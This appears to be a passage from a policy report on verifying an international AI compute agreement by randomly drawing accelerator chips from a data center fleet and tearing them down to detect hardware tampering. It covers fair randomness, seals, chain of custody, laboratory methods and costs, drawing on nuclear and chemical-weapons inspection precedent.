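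Equipment sometimes fails, so each side could leave a sealed copy of its number with a neutral embassy, which would open it only if the number didn't arrive on time. The two sides should do this after exchanging hashes, so that a leak from the embassy can't help either side change its number. A leak could still reveal the list early.

Having the host reveal first, as in the steps above, also helps. The inspector can then spoil the draw, but has little to gain from doing so. An inspector hoping to get one particular chip would need 336 draws on average, which becomes impractical if it forfeits every draw it spoils.

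### Beacons, dice and delays

The parties can instead arrange for nobody to know the list when they reveal their numbers. One way is to add a third number that becomes public a few minutes later, taken from a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. NIST's beacon format provides for a signed and time-stamped 512-bit number, for example once a minute. If the two sides must reveal by 11:55 and the seed also includes the beacon's number for noon, neither side can refuse to reveal because it dislikes which chips would be drawn.

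The beacon's operator now acts last, so the parties have to be able to trust it. China would have good reason to object to a beacon run by a US government agency. Kelsey and colleagues consider how an attacker might exploit a compromised beacon, for example by learning numbers early, influencing them, changing old ones or stopping the service. Their format makes some of this harder. Each number is cryptographically linked to the one before, so an operator can't change old numbers unnoticed. The operator can also include outside information that nobody could have known earlier, which limits how far ahead it can calculate the numbers.

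NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder created another beacon that gets its numbers from a Bell test, a quantum experiment with inherently random results. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (2025) reports a mathematical bound on how far its numbers could depart from perfect randomness. The bound helps guard against a faulty generator, but it doesn't prove that nobody saw the numbers before publication. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* describes a beacon that a network of participants runs together. Rivals might find this beacon easier to accept if neither had influence over many of the participants.

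Two rivals could also each run a beacon. Kelsey and colleagues explain how to combine two beacons so that only one needs to be run honestly. Each beacon publishes the hash of a random value and releases the value in its next announcement. The user collects the hashes from both beacons, waits for the values, checks them against the hashes and then hashes everything together. If either beacon misses an announcement, the user must abandon the attempt. A dishonest operator could therefore see the other beacon's value and then withhold its own, so the agreement would have to treat a missing announcement as a refusal.

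Dice are simpler, and people can follow the procedure without understanding cryptography. Colorado's election officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit seed, which a program uses to choose ballots for an audit. Two delegations in the same room could each roll a ten-sided die under a cup, lift the cups together and write down the last digit of the sum, repeating this 20 times to get a seed. A loaded die wouldn't help one side as long as the other side's die was fair. Because both delegations would be in the room, neither could walk out and blame a network fault.

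A *delay function* requires no outside source or meeting. It is a long calculation whose steps a computer has to do in order, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. In some versions, others can check the answer quickly. If both sides have five minutes to reveal their numbers, and turning those numbers into a seed takes at least an hour, neither side can know the list before the deadline. A state may have faster hardware than anyone expects, so the delay should be many times longer than the time allowed for revealing.

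### How chemical weapons inspectors choose sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a third party, the technical staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to choose at random which ordinary chemical plants its inspectors visit, for example with specially designed software. These plants include large producers of certain chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The selection is weighted, and one factor is a fair geographical spread.

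Slides from the OPCW show that staff prepare by checking the declarations, running several rounds of simulations, looking at how the selected sites are spread across countries and correcting the data if necessary. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program. The method in use in 2011 dated from 2007, according to the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011).

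The rules also limit the burden on the host. Regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), which handles these inspections for the US Commerce Department, allow at most two inspections a year at any one of these plants, and at most 20 a year in the United States for these plants and one other category combined.

An AI agreement could copy the data freeze and the annual limits. Geographical weighting would be less useful, because it spreads the burden among many countries but doesn't make cheating easier to catch. Simulations are a good way to find errors, but the final run needs a new random number, or anyone who saw the last simulation would know the result. The larger difference is that OPCW members have already accepted a common organization to run the program, while two AI rivals may not have one.

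### Picks based on intelligence

Besides routine inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious facility in another member state, even an undeclared one, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Nuclear inspectors have also depended on tips. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. The fourth state was Iraq, where the IAEA had special powers after the Gulf War.

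Those tips concerned whole sites, but a tip about particular chips could be just as valuable, especially when the host has tampered with only a few. Suppose an informant says that ten chips in a group of 500 have hidden circuits. If inspectors take 50 chips from that group, they have about a 65% chance of getting at least one of the ten. Adding 50 chips to the random draw instead would raise the chance only from 2.9% to 3.4%.

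The inspector may therefore want a small quota of directed picks. If 30 of the 298 picks were directed and the tips behind them were worthless, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips would fall from 95% to about 93%. The parties could avoid this loss by inspecting the 30 in addition to 298 random picks. Either way, a clean result from directed picks is little evidence about the rest of the fleet, so inspectors should leave these chips out when they calculate what the random sample shows.

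Directed picks also bring back the host's fears of espionage and planted chips. One compromise is to let the inspector name a group of several hundred chips, such as a lot or a data hall, and then draw at random from it. The inspector can still follow up a tip but can't demand a particular chip. This also protects the informant somewhat, because the host learns less about what the inspector knows. The inspector should commit to the group before the main draw and stay within an annual limit on directed picks.

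### Notice and freezing

The host needs some notice that inspectors are coming, but it should get almost no notice of which chips they will take. Baker reports that the IAEA traditionally had to give 24 hours' notice for inspections of declared nuclear sites. States that accept an additional agreement allow access with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours seems reasonable for a data center if cameras already cover the racks and exits.

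The draw should wait until inspectors are inside the facility. *Chain of Custody and Ballot Accounting*, a guide to good practice in election audits, recommends starting an audit as soon as possible after the random selection. Delay is even more dangerous with chips. If 1,000 chips have been tampered with, a draw of 298 includes about three of them on average, so a host that saw the draw early might need to swap only three boards to pass.

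As soon as the list comes out, the host should stop all physical access to the chosen racks and all changes to their firmware. It can have a short, fixed time to save running work before shutting down the servers that hold the chosen chips. Shutting down whole racks would often be excessive. If the fleet were in racks of 72 chips, a draw of 298 chips would come from about 268 racks, which hold 19% of the host's computing power. The other servers can keep running as long as nobody opens or moves them.

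Inspectors will struggle to watch hundreds of racks at once, so they could draw about 30 chips at a time, using a new random number for each batch and collecting one batch before drawing the next. The host would then never know more than one batch of selections in advance.

### Broken, missing and refused chips

A chosen chip that no longer works should go to the laboratory like any other. If the host can't find a chosen chip, it should have a short deadline to produce the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would respond to a late or missing chip with further investigation or an on-site audit. This is fairer to an honest host than failing it immediately. If an honest host had lost track of 12 chips without noticing, a draw of 298 would have about a 3.5% chance of including one. If the investigation finds neither the chip nor convincing evidence of what happened to it, the chip should count as tampered.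 Otherwise, a cheating host will say it has lost the chips it doesn't want examined.

A claim that a chip is too sensitive to release is harder to handle. Even a few permitted refusals are very costly, because a cheating host will save them for its tampered chips. With 298 chips drawn from 100,000, of which 1,000 are tampered, the effect is:

| Refusals allowed | Chance of catching the host | Draw needed to restore 95% |
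|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 298 |
| 1 | 80% | about 470 |
| 2 | 57% | about 630 |
| 3 | 35% | about 770 |
| 5 | 8% | about 1,050 |

If the host can refuse five chips, less than 2% of the sample, it can usually hold back all the tampered ones, because the draw usually includes five or fewer tampered chips. Replacing each refused chip with another random one raises the chance of catching the host only from 8% to 9%.

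The safest rule is to treat a host's refusal to hand over a selected chip as a failed inspection. Hosts should rarely need to refuse, because the secret is usually the data on the chip rather than the chip itself. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the host can revoke any keys stored permanently on the chip.

If a host won't accept such a strict rule, the parties could allow one refusal, which would trigger a second draw of 298 chips with no refusals allowed. The chance of catching 1,000 tampered chips would then be about 94%. A refusal would cost an honest host another $12 million of hardware at Blackwell prices, so the host would have good reason to refuse only to protect a real secret.

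The host could also exempt a limited number of chips before the draw. If it exempts 200, it can tamper with all of them and random teardown will never find them. That may be tolerable if a violation requires 1,000 chips, but not if one chip is enough to steal a model. Exempt chips would need some other form of supervision, such as a joint guard.

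## Moving the chosen chips from rack to laboratory

Random sampling fails if the host can replace a tampered chip with a clean one before it reaches the laboratory. Inspectors need *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken basis for believing that the chip they examine is the one they drew and that nobody has altered it since. The IAEA relies on *containment*, meaning walls, containers and other structures that stop people from reaching an item unnoticed, and on *surveillance* by inspectors and cameras to maintain this continuity.

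The host needs continuity too. One confirmed tampered chip fails the whole group, so an inspector who could swap or alter a single chip in transit could fabricate a violation. Inside the data center, the main risk is cheating by the host, but once the chip leaves, cheating by the inspector is an equal risk.

Suppose the selection program has picked a batch of 30 chips, including the one listed in row 48,213 of the inventory, which is on board 5 of the third server in rack 1,507. A joint team of four goes to collect it. A host technician handles the hardware while a colleague watches. One inspector checks identifiers and seals, and another keeps the record.

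The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* divides the work similarly. The host's staff normally take samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence. They also take any photographs the inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy. This arrangement would suit a host that doesn't want a rival's cameras near its servers.

### Before the first joint seal

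A chosen chip is most vulnerable to substitution after the draw and before both sides have sealed it in an enclosure. During that time, the host knows which chips it would need to replace, and its staff know the building.

Suppose the host has tampered with 1,000 chips and, whenever one is drawn, has a 50% chance of swapping it before the seal goes on. Its risk of getting caught in a draw of 298 then falls from 95% to about 78%. With a 90% chance of swapping each one, the risk falls to about 26%.

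The best way to shorten this interval is to seal the racks first and remove the chips later. Suppose five joint teams each need 40 minutes to shut down a server, remove a board and pack it. The last of the 30 chips would then go into its container after four hours. If sealing a rack takes five minutes, the same teams could seal all 30 racks within half an hour and then come back for the boards. The IAEA similarly uses seals to "freeze" nuclear material that it hasn't yet verified.

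Teams can save more time by waiting in the data halls before the draw. They should also review the camera footage of rack 1,507 from the announcement of the inspection until they sealed the rack. A gap in the footage, an open rack or a server that powered off early would be a reason to investigate.

The parties could nearly eliminate the interval by keeping every rack under joint seal all year. With four servers to a rack, the host has 3,125 racks, which is manageable given that IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. But a resident joint team would have to attend every repair, including about 450 chip replacements a year.

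Sealing the rack doesn't stop the host from reaching the chip over the network. If the host gets a few minutes to save running work, it can overwrite altered firmware with the approved version in that time. Cutting the power immediately would prevent this. Large training runs save their progress regularly, so the host would lose only the work since the last save. If it saves every hour and the power cut stops a job that uses the whole cluster, it loses at most an hour, or about 0.01% of a year's computing. Ten batches in a year would raise the maximum loss to about 0.1%.

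Baker and colleagues list several ways to check that firmware is present continuously, not just during inspections, including a secure hardware counter that detects swaps, attestation requests at random times, and external sensors such as electricity meters. These could also expose a last-minute change, but a chip with a subverted root of trust might falsify its counter and attestations.

### Clearing the host's data without erasing evidence

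No model weights or user data may leave the building. Cutting the power clears the weights from the accelerator's main memory, but traces can remain readable for seconds or minutes, and for longer if the memory is cold. The team can therefore leave the board unpowered in its server for an agreed time, such as 15 minutes, and record when the wait began and ended.

The storage drives are elsewhere in the server and stay with the host. If the parties have agreed to take whole servers, the host should remove the drives before transport, as Shavit suggests, and the inspectors should watch.

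Other memory on the board keeps its contents without power. It typically holds firmware, identification data and an error log, any of which could contain evidence of tampering. The host therefore mustn't reinstall firmware, restore factory settings or run a program that erases this memory. The technician should also leave the heat sink in place, because removing it could scrape away marks on the package. In Shavit's logging scheme, the chip may also store fingerprints of its training runs in permanent memory. Inspectors need these fingerprints, which don't reveal the model.

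If the host worries that someone has hidden secrets in the permanent memory, it can copy the contents with a reader that can't write to the board, check the copy and give the inspector a hash of it. The laboratory can then compare the contents with the approved firmware and report only whether they match, leaving the host to explain any difference. Chemical inspections offer a precedent for limiting the analysis. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Samples*, inspectors may be restricted to checking whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products.

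MacArthur and colleagues propose designing inspection equipment so that no part of it holds sensitive information once the power is off. Future accelerators could be designed the same way, except that they would still hold their keys. Because the laboratory might extract a chip's signing key, the parties should revoke that key as soon as the chip has passed its last identity check.

### Confirming that it is the right chip

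Shavit's serial-number check also helps show that the host hasn't secretly sold the chip. This check isn't enough against a state. A host could keep an untouched chip in storage and run a tampered one in the rack under the same number. When inspectors draw that number, the host can bring out the untouched chip, which will pass every identity check because the number really belongs to it.

Inspectors should therefore check the chip while it is still in the rack, and again on the bench. These are the main checks:

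| Check | What inspectors do | Could a tampered chip imitate the right one? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Read the labels on the package and board | Yes, with copied labels |
| Electronic serial number | Ask the chip for its number | Yes, if the host has altered the part that reports it |
| Signed challenge | Ask the chip to sign a new random number with its secret key | Yes, if the host has copied the key or can pass the request to the genuine chip |
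| Electronic fingerprint | Use the chip's own circuits to measure random variations in its silicon | Sometimes, if it can replay or predict the answers |
| External fingerprint | Compare detailed images of the package with earlier ones | Probably not, if the images are detailed enough |

The inspector chooses a new number for each signed challenge, so a recording of an old answer is useless. The inspector then checks the signature against a public key that the host listed in the inventory. In the rack, a tampered chip might forward the request over the network to the genuine one. To prevent this, the team can repeat the challenge on a test server with no network connection, but only after copying the chip's permanent memory, because a chip with power could erase the evidence it holds.

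Electronic fingerprints rely on tiny manufacturing differences that even the manufacturer can't control. Engineers call the circuits that measure these differences *physical unclonable functions*. Despite the name, researchers have trained software to predict the outputs of some designs. The measurement also passes through circuits that the host may have altered.

External fingerprints avoid that problem. Magnification reveals each package's unique surface texture, and X-ray images show a random pattern of small voids in the solder beneath it. Copying both would be extremely hard. High X-ray doses can disturb stored data, so the parties should agree on a dose limit.

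External fingerprints need an earlier image for comparison. If the team photographs the package in rack 1,507 on the day of the draw, the laboratory can confirm that it received the same package, but it can't tell whether the host had already swapped it. Images from delivery don't solve this, because the host could keep the delivered chip in a cupboard, run a different one, and put the original back before the team photographs it. Inspectors need images of the running chips taken before the draw.

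Recording a fleet of 100,000 packages at two minutes each would take ten people about 42 eight-hour days, plus the time to remove and replace the boards. Recording a random 20% is more practical. If the draw then picks three tampered chips that were in the racks during the recording, and the host swaps all three, there is about a 49% chance that at least one substitute won't match the image of the chip it replaced.

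The laboratory can also check the chip by reading the number that the manufacturer burned into the silicon. But a manufacturer helping the host could make an untampered twin with the same number and key, and only the external fingerprint would then distinguish the two.

### Two seals on every container

After the identity checks, the technician packs board 5 in an antistatic bag and places it in a rigid container that both sides have examined while empty. Each side then applies its own seal, so neither can tamper with the contents without getting past a seal the other made. If only the host sealed the container, the host could open it and apply a new seal. If only the inspector sealed it, the host couldn't prove that the inspector hadn't planted something.

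An intact seal may also be a replacement, so each side photographs the seals when they are attached and compares them with the photographs at every later check. The IAEA's 2022 glossary stresses that inspectors have to examine the container, the means of attaching the seal and the seal itself. If they checked only the seal, they could miss that someone had opened the container by removing its back.

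The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal since the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire loop through the enclosure and snaps a cap onto the seal's base. The inside surfaces of the cap and base have unique markings. On a later visit, an inspector checks the wire and the enclosure for tampering, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff verify it.

A newer version lets inspectors check for tampering on the spot with a handheld reader, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which described it as in pilot use. This would help chip inspectors because a container changes hands several times in a few days, and they can't wait for headquarters each time.

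The IAEA also uses electronic seals, which monitor a loop, often of optical fiber, and log each time someone opens or closes it. A host may object to a rival's electronics in its data center, so the inspector could bring extra seals and let the host choose some to take apart, as in the random selection of warhead instruments.

Roger Johnston and colleagues, at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, studied more than 200 seal designs, from cheap plastic strips to advanced electronic devices. They reported that people could defeat the seals quickly with simple tools, and that high-technology seals were often no better than cheap ones. But they found that many seals would work much better if the people checking them had proper training.

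These findings cover seals in general and don't give a failure rate for the IAEA's. IAEA staff or outside experts assess the agency's equipment for vulnerabilities before the agency authorizes it, but the detailed results aren't generally public. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2024), the IAEA wanted a replacement for the metal seal to have a unique identifier, be protected against counterfeiting and be difficult to repair once damaged, among other things.

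If a chip must be stored for months before teardown, its container needs guards or cameras as well as a seal. The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together when material would be difficult to verify again. Chips awaiting teardown pose the same difficulty, because a later check may not reveal whether someone restored the firmware or removed a probe.

### Teardown on site or at a neutral laboratory

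The simplest way to avoid the risks of transport is to take the chips apart at the data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for on-site analysis where possible. The OPCW told the treaty's first review conference that some inspected states had analyzed samples on their own equipment, at the inspectors' request and in their presence.

Chemical inspectors can bring a suitable instrument, but tearing down a chip requires electron microscopes, hazardous chemicals and perhaps months of work. Inspectors would have to guard the equipment day and night in a building the host controls, and the host would have a rival's staff on site all that time.

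A laboratory at a neutral site can serve several data centers, and neither side controls the building, but the parties have to protect the chips on the way there. A neutral site seems the better choice for teardown, since two escorts can watch a container more easily than a few inspectors can watch a laboratory inside a host's building. The chips should still be identified and sealed at the rack.

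Chemical inspectors already have a procedure for samples that leave the site:

1. The host's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch.
2. The inspectors divide it into eight portions. According to the OPCW, one goes to the host for reference, two are for testing on site, and five are for possible testing elsewhere.
3. The team leader advises the OPCW's Director-General on whether off-site testing is necessary.
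4. Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the inspectors give the host their preliminary findings and a list of the samples they are taking. The team leader signs the document, and the host countersigns to show that it has seen it.
5. The samples go to at least two approved laboratories, which return whatever they don't use.

Inspectors could use the countersigned list for chips without changing it. Because countersigning doesn't imply agreement, a host has little excuse for refusing to sign. The reference portion is harder to adapt, since nobody can divide a chip into eight equal parts. The host has to rely instead on the seals, the images and its right to have someone present.

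The convention also makes samples in transit inviolable and exempt from customs duties, including in countries they pass through. An AI agreement would need similar terms and an exemption from export controls on chips. Otherwise, a customs officer could lawfully open the container or hold it for weeks.

Escorts from both sides should travel with the chips, and each handover needs a recorded time, a seal check and signatures. Under US rules for chemical samples, the facility may give the sample to the leader of the US host team, who then releases it to the inspectors. This way, the host government knows what has left the facility.

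Storage may take much longer than transport. If the laboratory can take apart five chips a week, the last of 298 will wait more than a year. The chips should wait in a vault that needs a key from each side to open, with continuous camera recording and regular seal checks. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis* is United Nations guidance for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. It has investigators maintain the chain of custody until the samples are destroyed. Each chip's custody record should likewise continue until both sides agree to destroy the remains.

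The laboratory's staff need to be good at maintaining chain of custody as well as at microscopy. Under the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* program, laboratories must pass regular tests of both chain of custody and analysis. The parties could test a chip laboratory by sending it a container with a mismatched seal and checking whether the staff notice.

### The record for one chip

The record for the chip in row 48,213 might look like this, with a last column for what inspectors should look out for:

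| Time and step | Present | What the record contains | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00, draw | Both delegations | Seed, row number, rack position, camera status | Gap in the footage |
| 10:12, freezing | Joint team | Images and numbers of the seals on rack 1,507 | Open rack, or a server already off |
| 10:40, challenge and shutdown | Joint team, host operator | Random number, signed answer, time of power cut | Wrong signature, or a recent firmware change |
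| 11:00, removal | Joint team | Length of wait without power, photographs of board 5 before and after removal | Fresh tool marks, or an extra part |
| 11:15, identity | Joint team | Package, board and chip numbers, images of the package | Mismatch with the inventory or earlier images |
| 11:30, sealing | Joint team | Container number, weight, images of both seals | Seal number already in use |
| Day 2, transport | Escorts from both sides | Route, times, seal checks, signatures | Unexplained stop, or a damaged seal |
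| Days 3 to 40, storage | Guards from both sides | Every entry to the vault, weekly seal checks | Entry by one side alone |
| Day 41, opening | Both sides, laboratory staff | Seals, weight and package compared with day 1 | Any difference |

Both sides sign each row and keep a copy. They also exchange a hash of the record each evening so that neither can change an entry later.

### When the chain breaks

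Rough handling will accidentally damage some seals. If it damages those on one container in 100, about three containers in a shipment of 298 will have damaged seals. Discarding three chips at random would lower the chance of catching a host with 1,000 tampered chips only from 95.0% to 94.9%. But if the host could choose which three to discard, the chance would fall to about 35%, the same as if it were allowed three refusals. The parties therefore can't simply discard every chip with a damaged seal.

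When nuclear inspectors find a broken seal, they check the material again rather than conclude that some is missing. This works only if they can still get to the material. In June 2022 Iran decided to remove the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and some other items, and that it would not be able to restore that knowledge.

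Inspectors also lost access to Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of it when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. The agency could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites by mid-November 2026.

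An AI agreement should therefore specify what happens if one side blocks access to a sealed chip. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. For the chip in row 48,213, the rule could be:

1. Whoever finds the break leaves the container closed and tells the other side by the fastest means available.
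2. Both sides establish who had control of the chip during the gap. They then open the container together and compare the package with the images from the rack.
3. If the images match, teardown goes ahead. A clean result counts for circuits built in at the factory, which nobody could have removed on the way without leaving traces. It doesn't count for the firmware or the board. Evidence of tampering counts against the host only if nobody could have done it during the gap.
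4. If the images don't match, or the chip is missing, the outcome depends on who had control. If the host did and can't explain the break, the chip counts as tampered. If the inspector did, the result is void and the inspector gets no replacement.
5. If both sides had control, they draw a replacement at random from the same stratum, up to a yearly limit. Beyond that limit, they suspend shipments and repeat the whole draw under new custody arrangements.

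## Taking the chips apart together and acting on the result

Whoever runs the laboratory can influence the result, and may learn things about the chips that the other side wants to keep secret. The parties have four main options:

| Laboratory | Who could falsify a result | Who could learn design secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The host's | The host, by doctoring images or supplying a false reference | Nobody new, if inspectors see only the result |
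| The inspector's | The inspector, by inventing a finding | The inspector |
| A neutral one | Its staff, if either side bribes or threatens them | The neutral country, and anyone who hacks the laboratory |
| A jointly run one | Neither side alone, if both watch every step | Both sides, unless they restrict what staff can see |

A jointly run laboratory on neutral ground seems the best choice. Each side could bring its own microscope and image a random tenth of the surfaces the other has imaged. If one side's software altered the pictures, the two sets would not match.

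Secrecy matters more for some chips than for others. A rival that can buy an H100 can take it apart in its own laboratory, so a joint teardown reveals little new about it. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a Canadian company, took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and concluded that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the dies. But identifying a die's maker is far easier than checking all its circuits. A chip that a company builds only for its own data centers is more sensitive. For any chip, detailed images might also help the inspector find flaws it could use to break into chips still running.

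To limit what staff learn, software could compare the images with the reference and display only the spots that differ. Both sides would have to examine that software first, since a rigged version could hide a difference.

### From reversible to irreversible steps

Steps that destroy evidence should come last:

1. Staff copy the chip's permanent memory, then run the chip and compare its answers, timing and power use with what the design predicts. Aarne and Petrie would also feed devices unusual inputs at this stage, before any imaging.
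2. They take X-ray and infrared images of the closed package.
3. They open the package and inspect the bare die.
4. They polish or etch away the layers of the die one at a time, imaging each with an electron microscope.

The early steps can expose a swapped die or a large added circuit, but not fine detail. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed circuits through the back of the silicon with a modified consumer camera. The method works on chips still attached to their boards if the back of the silicon is exposed. It shows features down to about a micron, which is enough to make out blocks of memory but not individual logic gates.

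X-rays can show more, but slowly. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST needed about ten hours to scan a region equal in volume to a cube 0.01 millimeters across. The chip was of an old generation with large features, and they had to thin it first. They say the industry has no great option for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging of details below 500 nanometers (nm).

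Imaging a layer with an electron microscope leaves it largely intact, but removing it to reach the next layer destroys the evidence. Both delegations should therefore sign off on the images of each layer before that layer is removed.

### What the images are compared with

The strongest reference is an agreed layout, the design file the factory uses to place every shape on the chip. The manufacturer should commit to this file with a hash before the draw. Otherwise, a manufacturer helping the host could supply a layout that already includes the tampering.

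Matching the layout doesn't rule out a backdoor in the design itself. The parties could check for one by extracting the circuit from the images and working out what it does. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) calls this kind of full analysis slow and labor-intensive, and says that authenticating a chip is much faster. Alternatively, the parties could rerun the programs that turned the design code into a layout. Baker and colleagues warn that these programs may give a different layout each time, and that modern design work can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

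If the manufacturer won't release the layout, the laboratory can use a reference, or "golden", chip instead. But it is hard to know whether the golden chip is genuine, and one from the same altered production line would match the tampered chips. Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2022), in *EVHA*, suggest building a small reference circuit into unused space on each chip. It would contain one of every type of logic cell, the small standard circuits that make up a chip. Engineers could test those cells electrically and then compare images of the rest of the chip with them. This is an option only for future chips.

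The laboratory can also compare the sampled chips with each other. If a technician altered 1,000 of the host's 100,000 chips, the few in the sample will differ from the rest. But if the factory altered all 100,000, the 298 chips in the sample will be identical, so comparing them won't expose the alteration. Adding chips of the same model from another owner helps if the factory altered only this host's order, but not if every chip of that model has the alteration.

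### What a laboratory found on real chips

Estimating how reliably the laboratory would detect tampering is hard without an experiment. One of the best available, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), looked for altered logic cells in four real chips, from the 90 nm generation down to 28 nm.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how one team secretly changed chips' design files because it couldn't add a Trojan to a finished chip. Another team then had to find the mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing what to look for or where. Each chip had ten mismatches. In four places the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the file.

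| Chip generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Unaltered cells flagged | Area imaged | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

On the 28 nm chip, the team found seven of the ten changes, including all four added cells but only three of the six replaced ones. The share of tampered chips that the laboratory would recognize could differ from 70%, because a host would choose the kind of change that is harder to find and might make more than one. With only six replaced cells tested, the true detection rate for that kind could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. If a tampered chip has two replaced cells and the laboratory has an independent 50% chance of spotting each,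 it will catch the chip 75% of the time.

Better analysis of the same images raised the detection rate. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found all six replaced cells on every chip, with 91 false flags on the 28 nm chip. But their method produced more than 5,000 false flags on the 65 nm chip, because it classified bright spots in the images as parts of the circuit. The test was also not blind, since the data and the earlier results were already public. They warn that some altered cells look the same as the originals in such images.

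The H100 has much smaller features than any of these chips, so the rates may not carry over. A joint laboratory can measure its own sensitivity the same way, by having a small group from both sides secretly plant changes in the copy of the layout that the analysts use. If the group plants 50 changes and the analysts find 45, the laboratory's sensitivity to such changes is about 90%. The analysts should pass this test before they open any of the host's chips, and the group should keep planting changes afterwards to keep the analysts alert.

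### Time and cost per chip

A search of research papers and news found no price for checking a whole AI chip this way, so any figure is a rough estimate. One microscope working at the speed of the 28 nm experiment would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of the H100's main die, which measures 814 mm².

Purpose-built equipment should be much faster. Al Hasan and colleagues aimed to scan a 16 mm² chip of the 22 nm generation in less than a day, which they described as ten times faster than existing technology. At one day per 16 mm², scanning one layer of an H100 would take about 51 days. If an hour of microscope time with an operator costs $200, scanning that layer would cost about $244,000 per chip, or $73 million for 298 chips. The chips would cost about $12 million at Blackwell prices.

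That estimate covers only the layer with the logic cells. The wiring layers above it add to the cost, although they are cheaper to image. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) relays an estimate that high-quality imaging of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, costs 16 times as much as imaging a wiring layer. So the laboratory work, more than the value of the chips, is likely to limit how many chips the parties can examine fully.

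### Ways to do less work

Aarne and Petrie would give every sampled device the cheaper tests and fully image only a random subset. Suppose the laboratory fully images 30 of the 298 chips. If the host has tampered with 1,000 chips in its fleet and only full imaging can reveal the tampering, the chance of catching the host falls from 95%, had all 298 been fully imaged, to about 26%. If the host has tampered with 10,000, imaging 30 chips still gives about a 96% chance. The parties should choose the 30 at random after the chips reach the laboratory.

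Baker and colleagues' shortcut of examining only the security module, with its root of trust, would cost even less. If the module takes up 1 mm², imaging one layer of it would take about 37 hours and cost about $7,500 under the same assumptions. Two microscopes could image that layer in all 298 chips in less than eight months. Combining this with full imaging of 30 chips makes sense, to cover the rest of the die.

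They also suggest working on several copies at once. For a chip with ten layers, technicians could grind each of ten copies down to a different layer and image them in parallel. This works well if the factory altered every chip in a lot, because the ten copies together give a complete picture of the alteration, but badly if the host altered chips one by one. A change on the fourth layer of one chip is visible only if technicians grind that chip to the fourth layer, and grinding deeper destroys the evidence. If the laboratory divided 298 chips evenly among ten layers, it would see each layer in only about 30 chips, and the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 individually altered chips would again be about 26%.

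Using more microscope beams saves time without this loss. Baker and colleagues point out that some machines for making chip masks, the stencils that factories use to print circuits, already have 260,000 beams each.

### When a genuine chip looks tampered with

Genuine chips differ from their reference for many innocent reasons. A repair depot may have replaced a part on the board. The manufacturer may have corrected the design partway through production, so that later lots have a slightly different layout. Manufacturers commonly switch off faulty sections of a die by blowing fuses, which gives two genuine chips different permanent settings. Dirt can also cause differences, and in the experiment by Puschner and colleagues, debris or dust affected 161 cells.

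Analysts can use records to explain many of these differences. The manufacturer should list every design revision and the lots it applies to, and the inventory should already include repairs. The parties should agree on these lists before the draw, or a host could invent a revision to explain whatever the laboratory finds.

Random errors are easier to filter out when the laboratory has several copies of a chip. At the error rate of the 28 nm experiment, about one in 4,100, the software would wrongly flag about 245,000 cells on every genuine chip with a billion logic cells. If these errors fall at random, two copies would share only about 60 wrongly flagged cells, and three would probably share none. An alteration made at the factory would appear in the same place on every copy. But discarding flags that don't recur would also discard an alteration to a single chip, so analysts should check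 every flag near the root of trust individually.

Some false alarms will remain. If 1% of genuine chips raise one, a sample of 298 chips from an honest host will produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time, and under a zero-acceptance plan with no second look, the host would fail each of those inspections. To reduce that risk to 5% in a single stage, the laboratory could wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,800 genuine chips.

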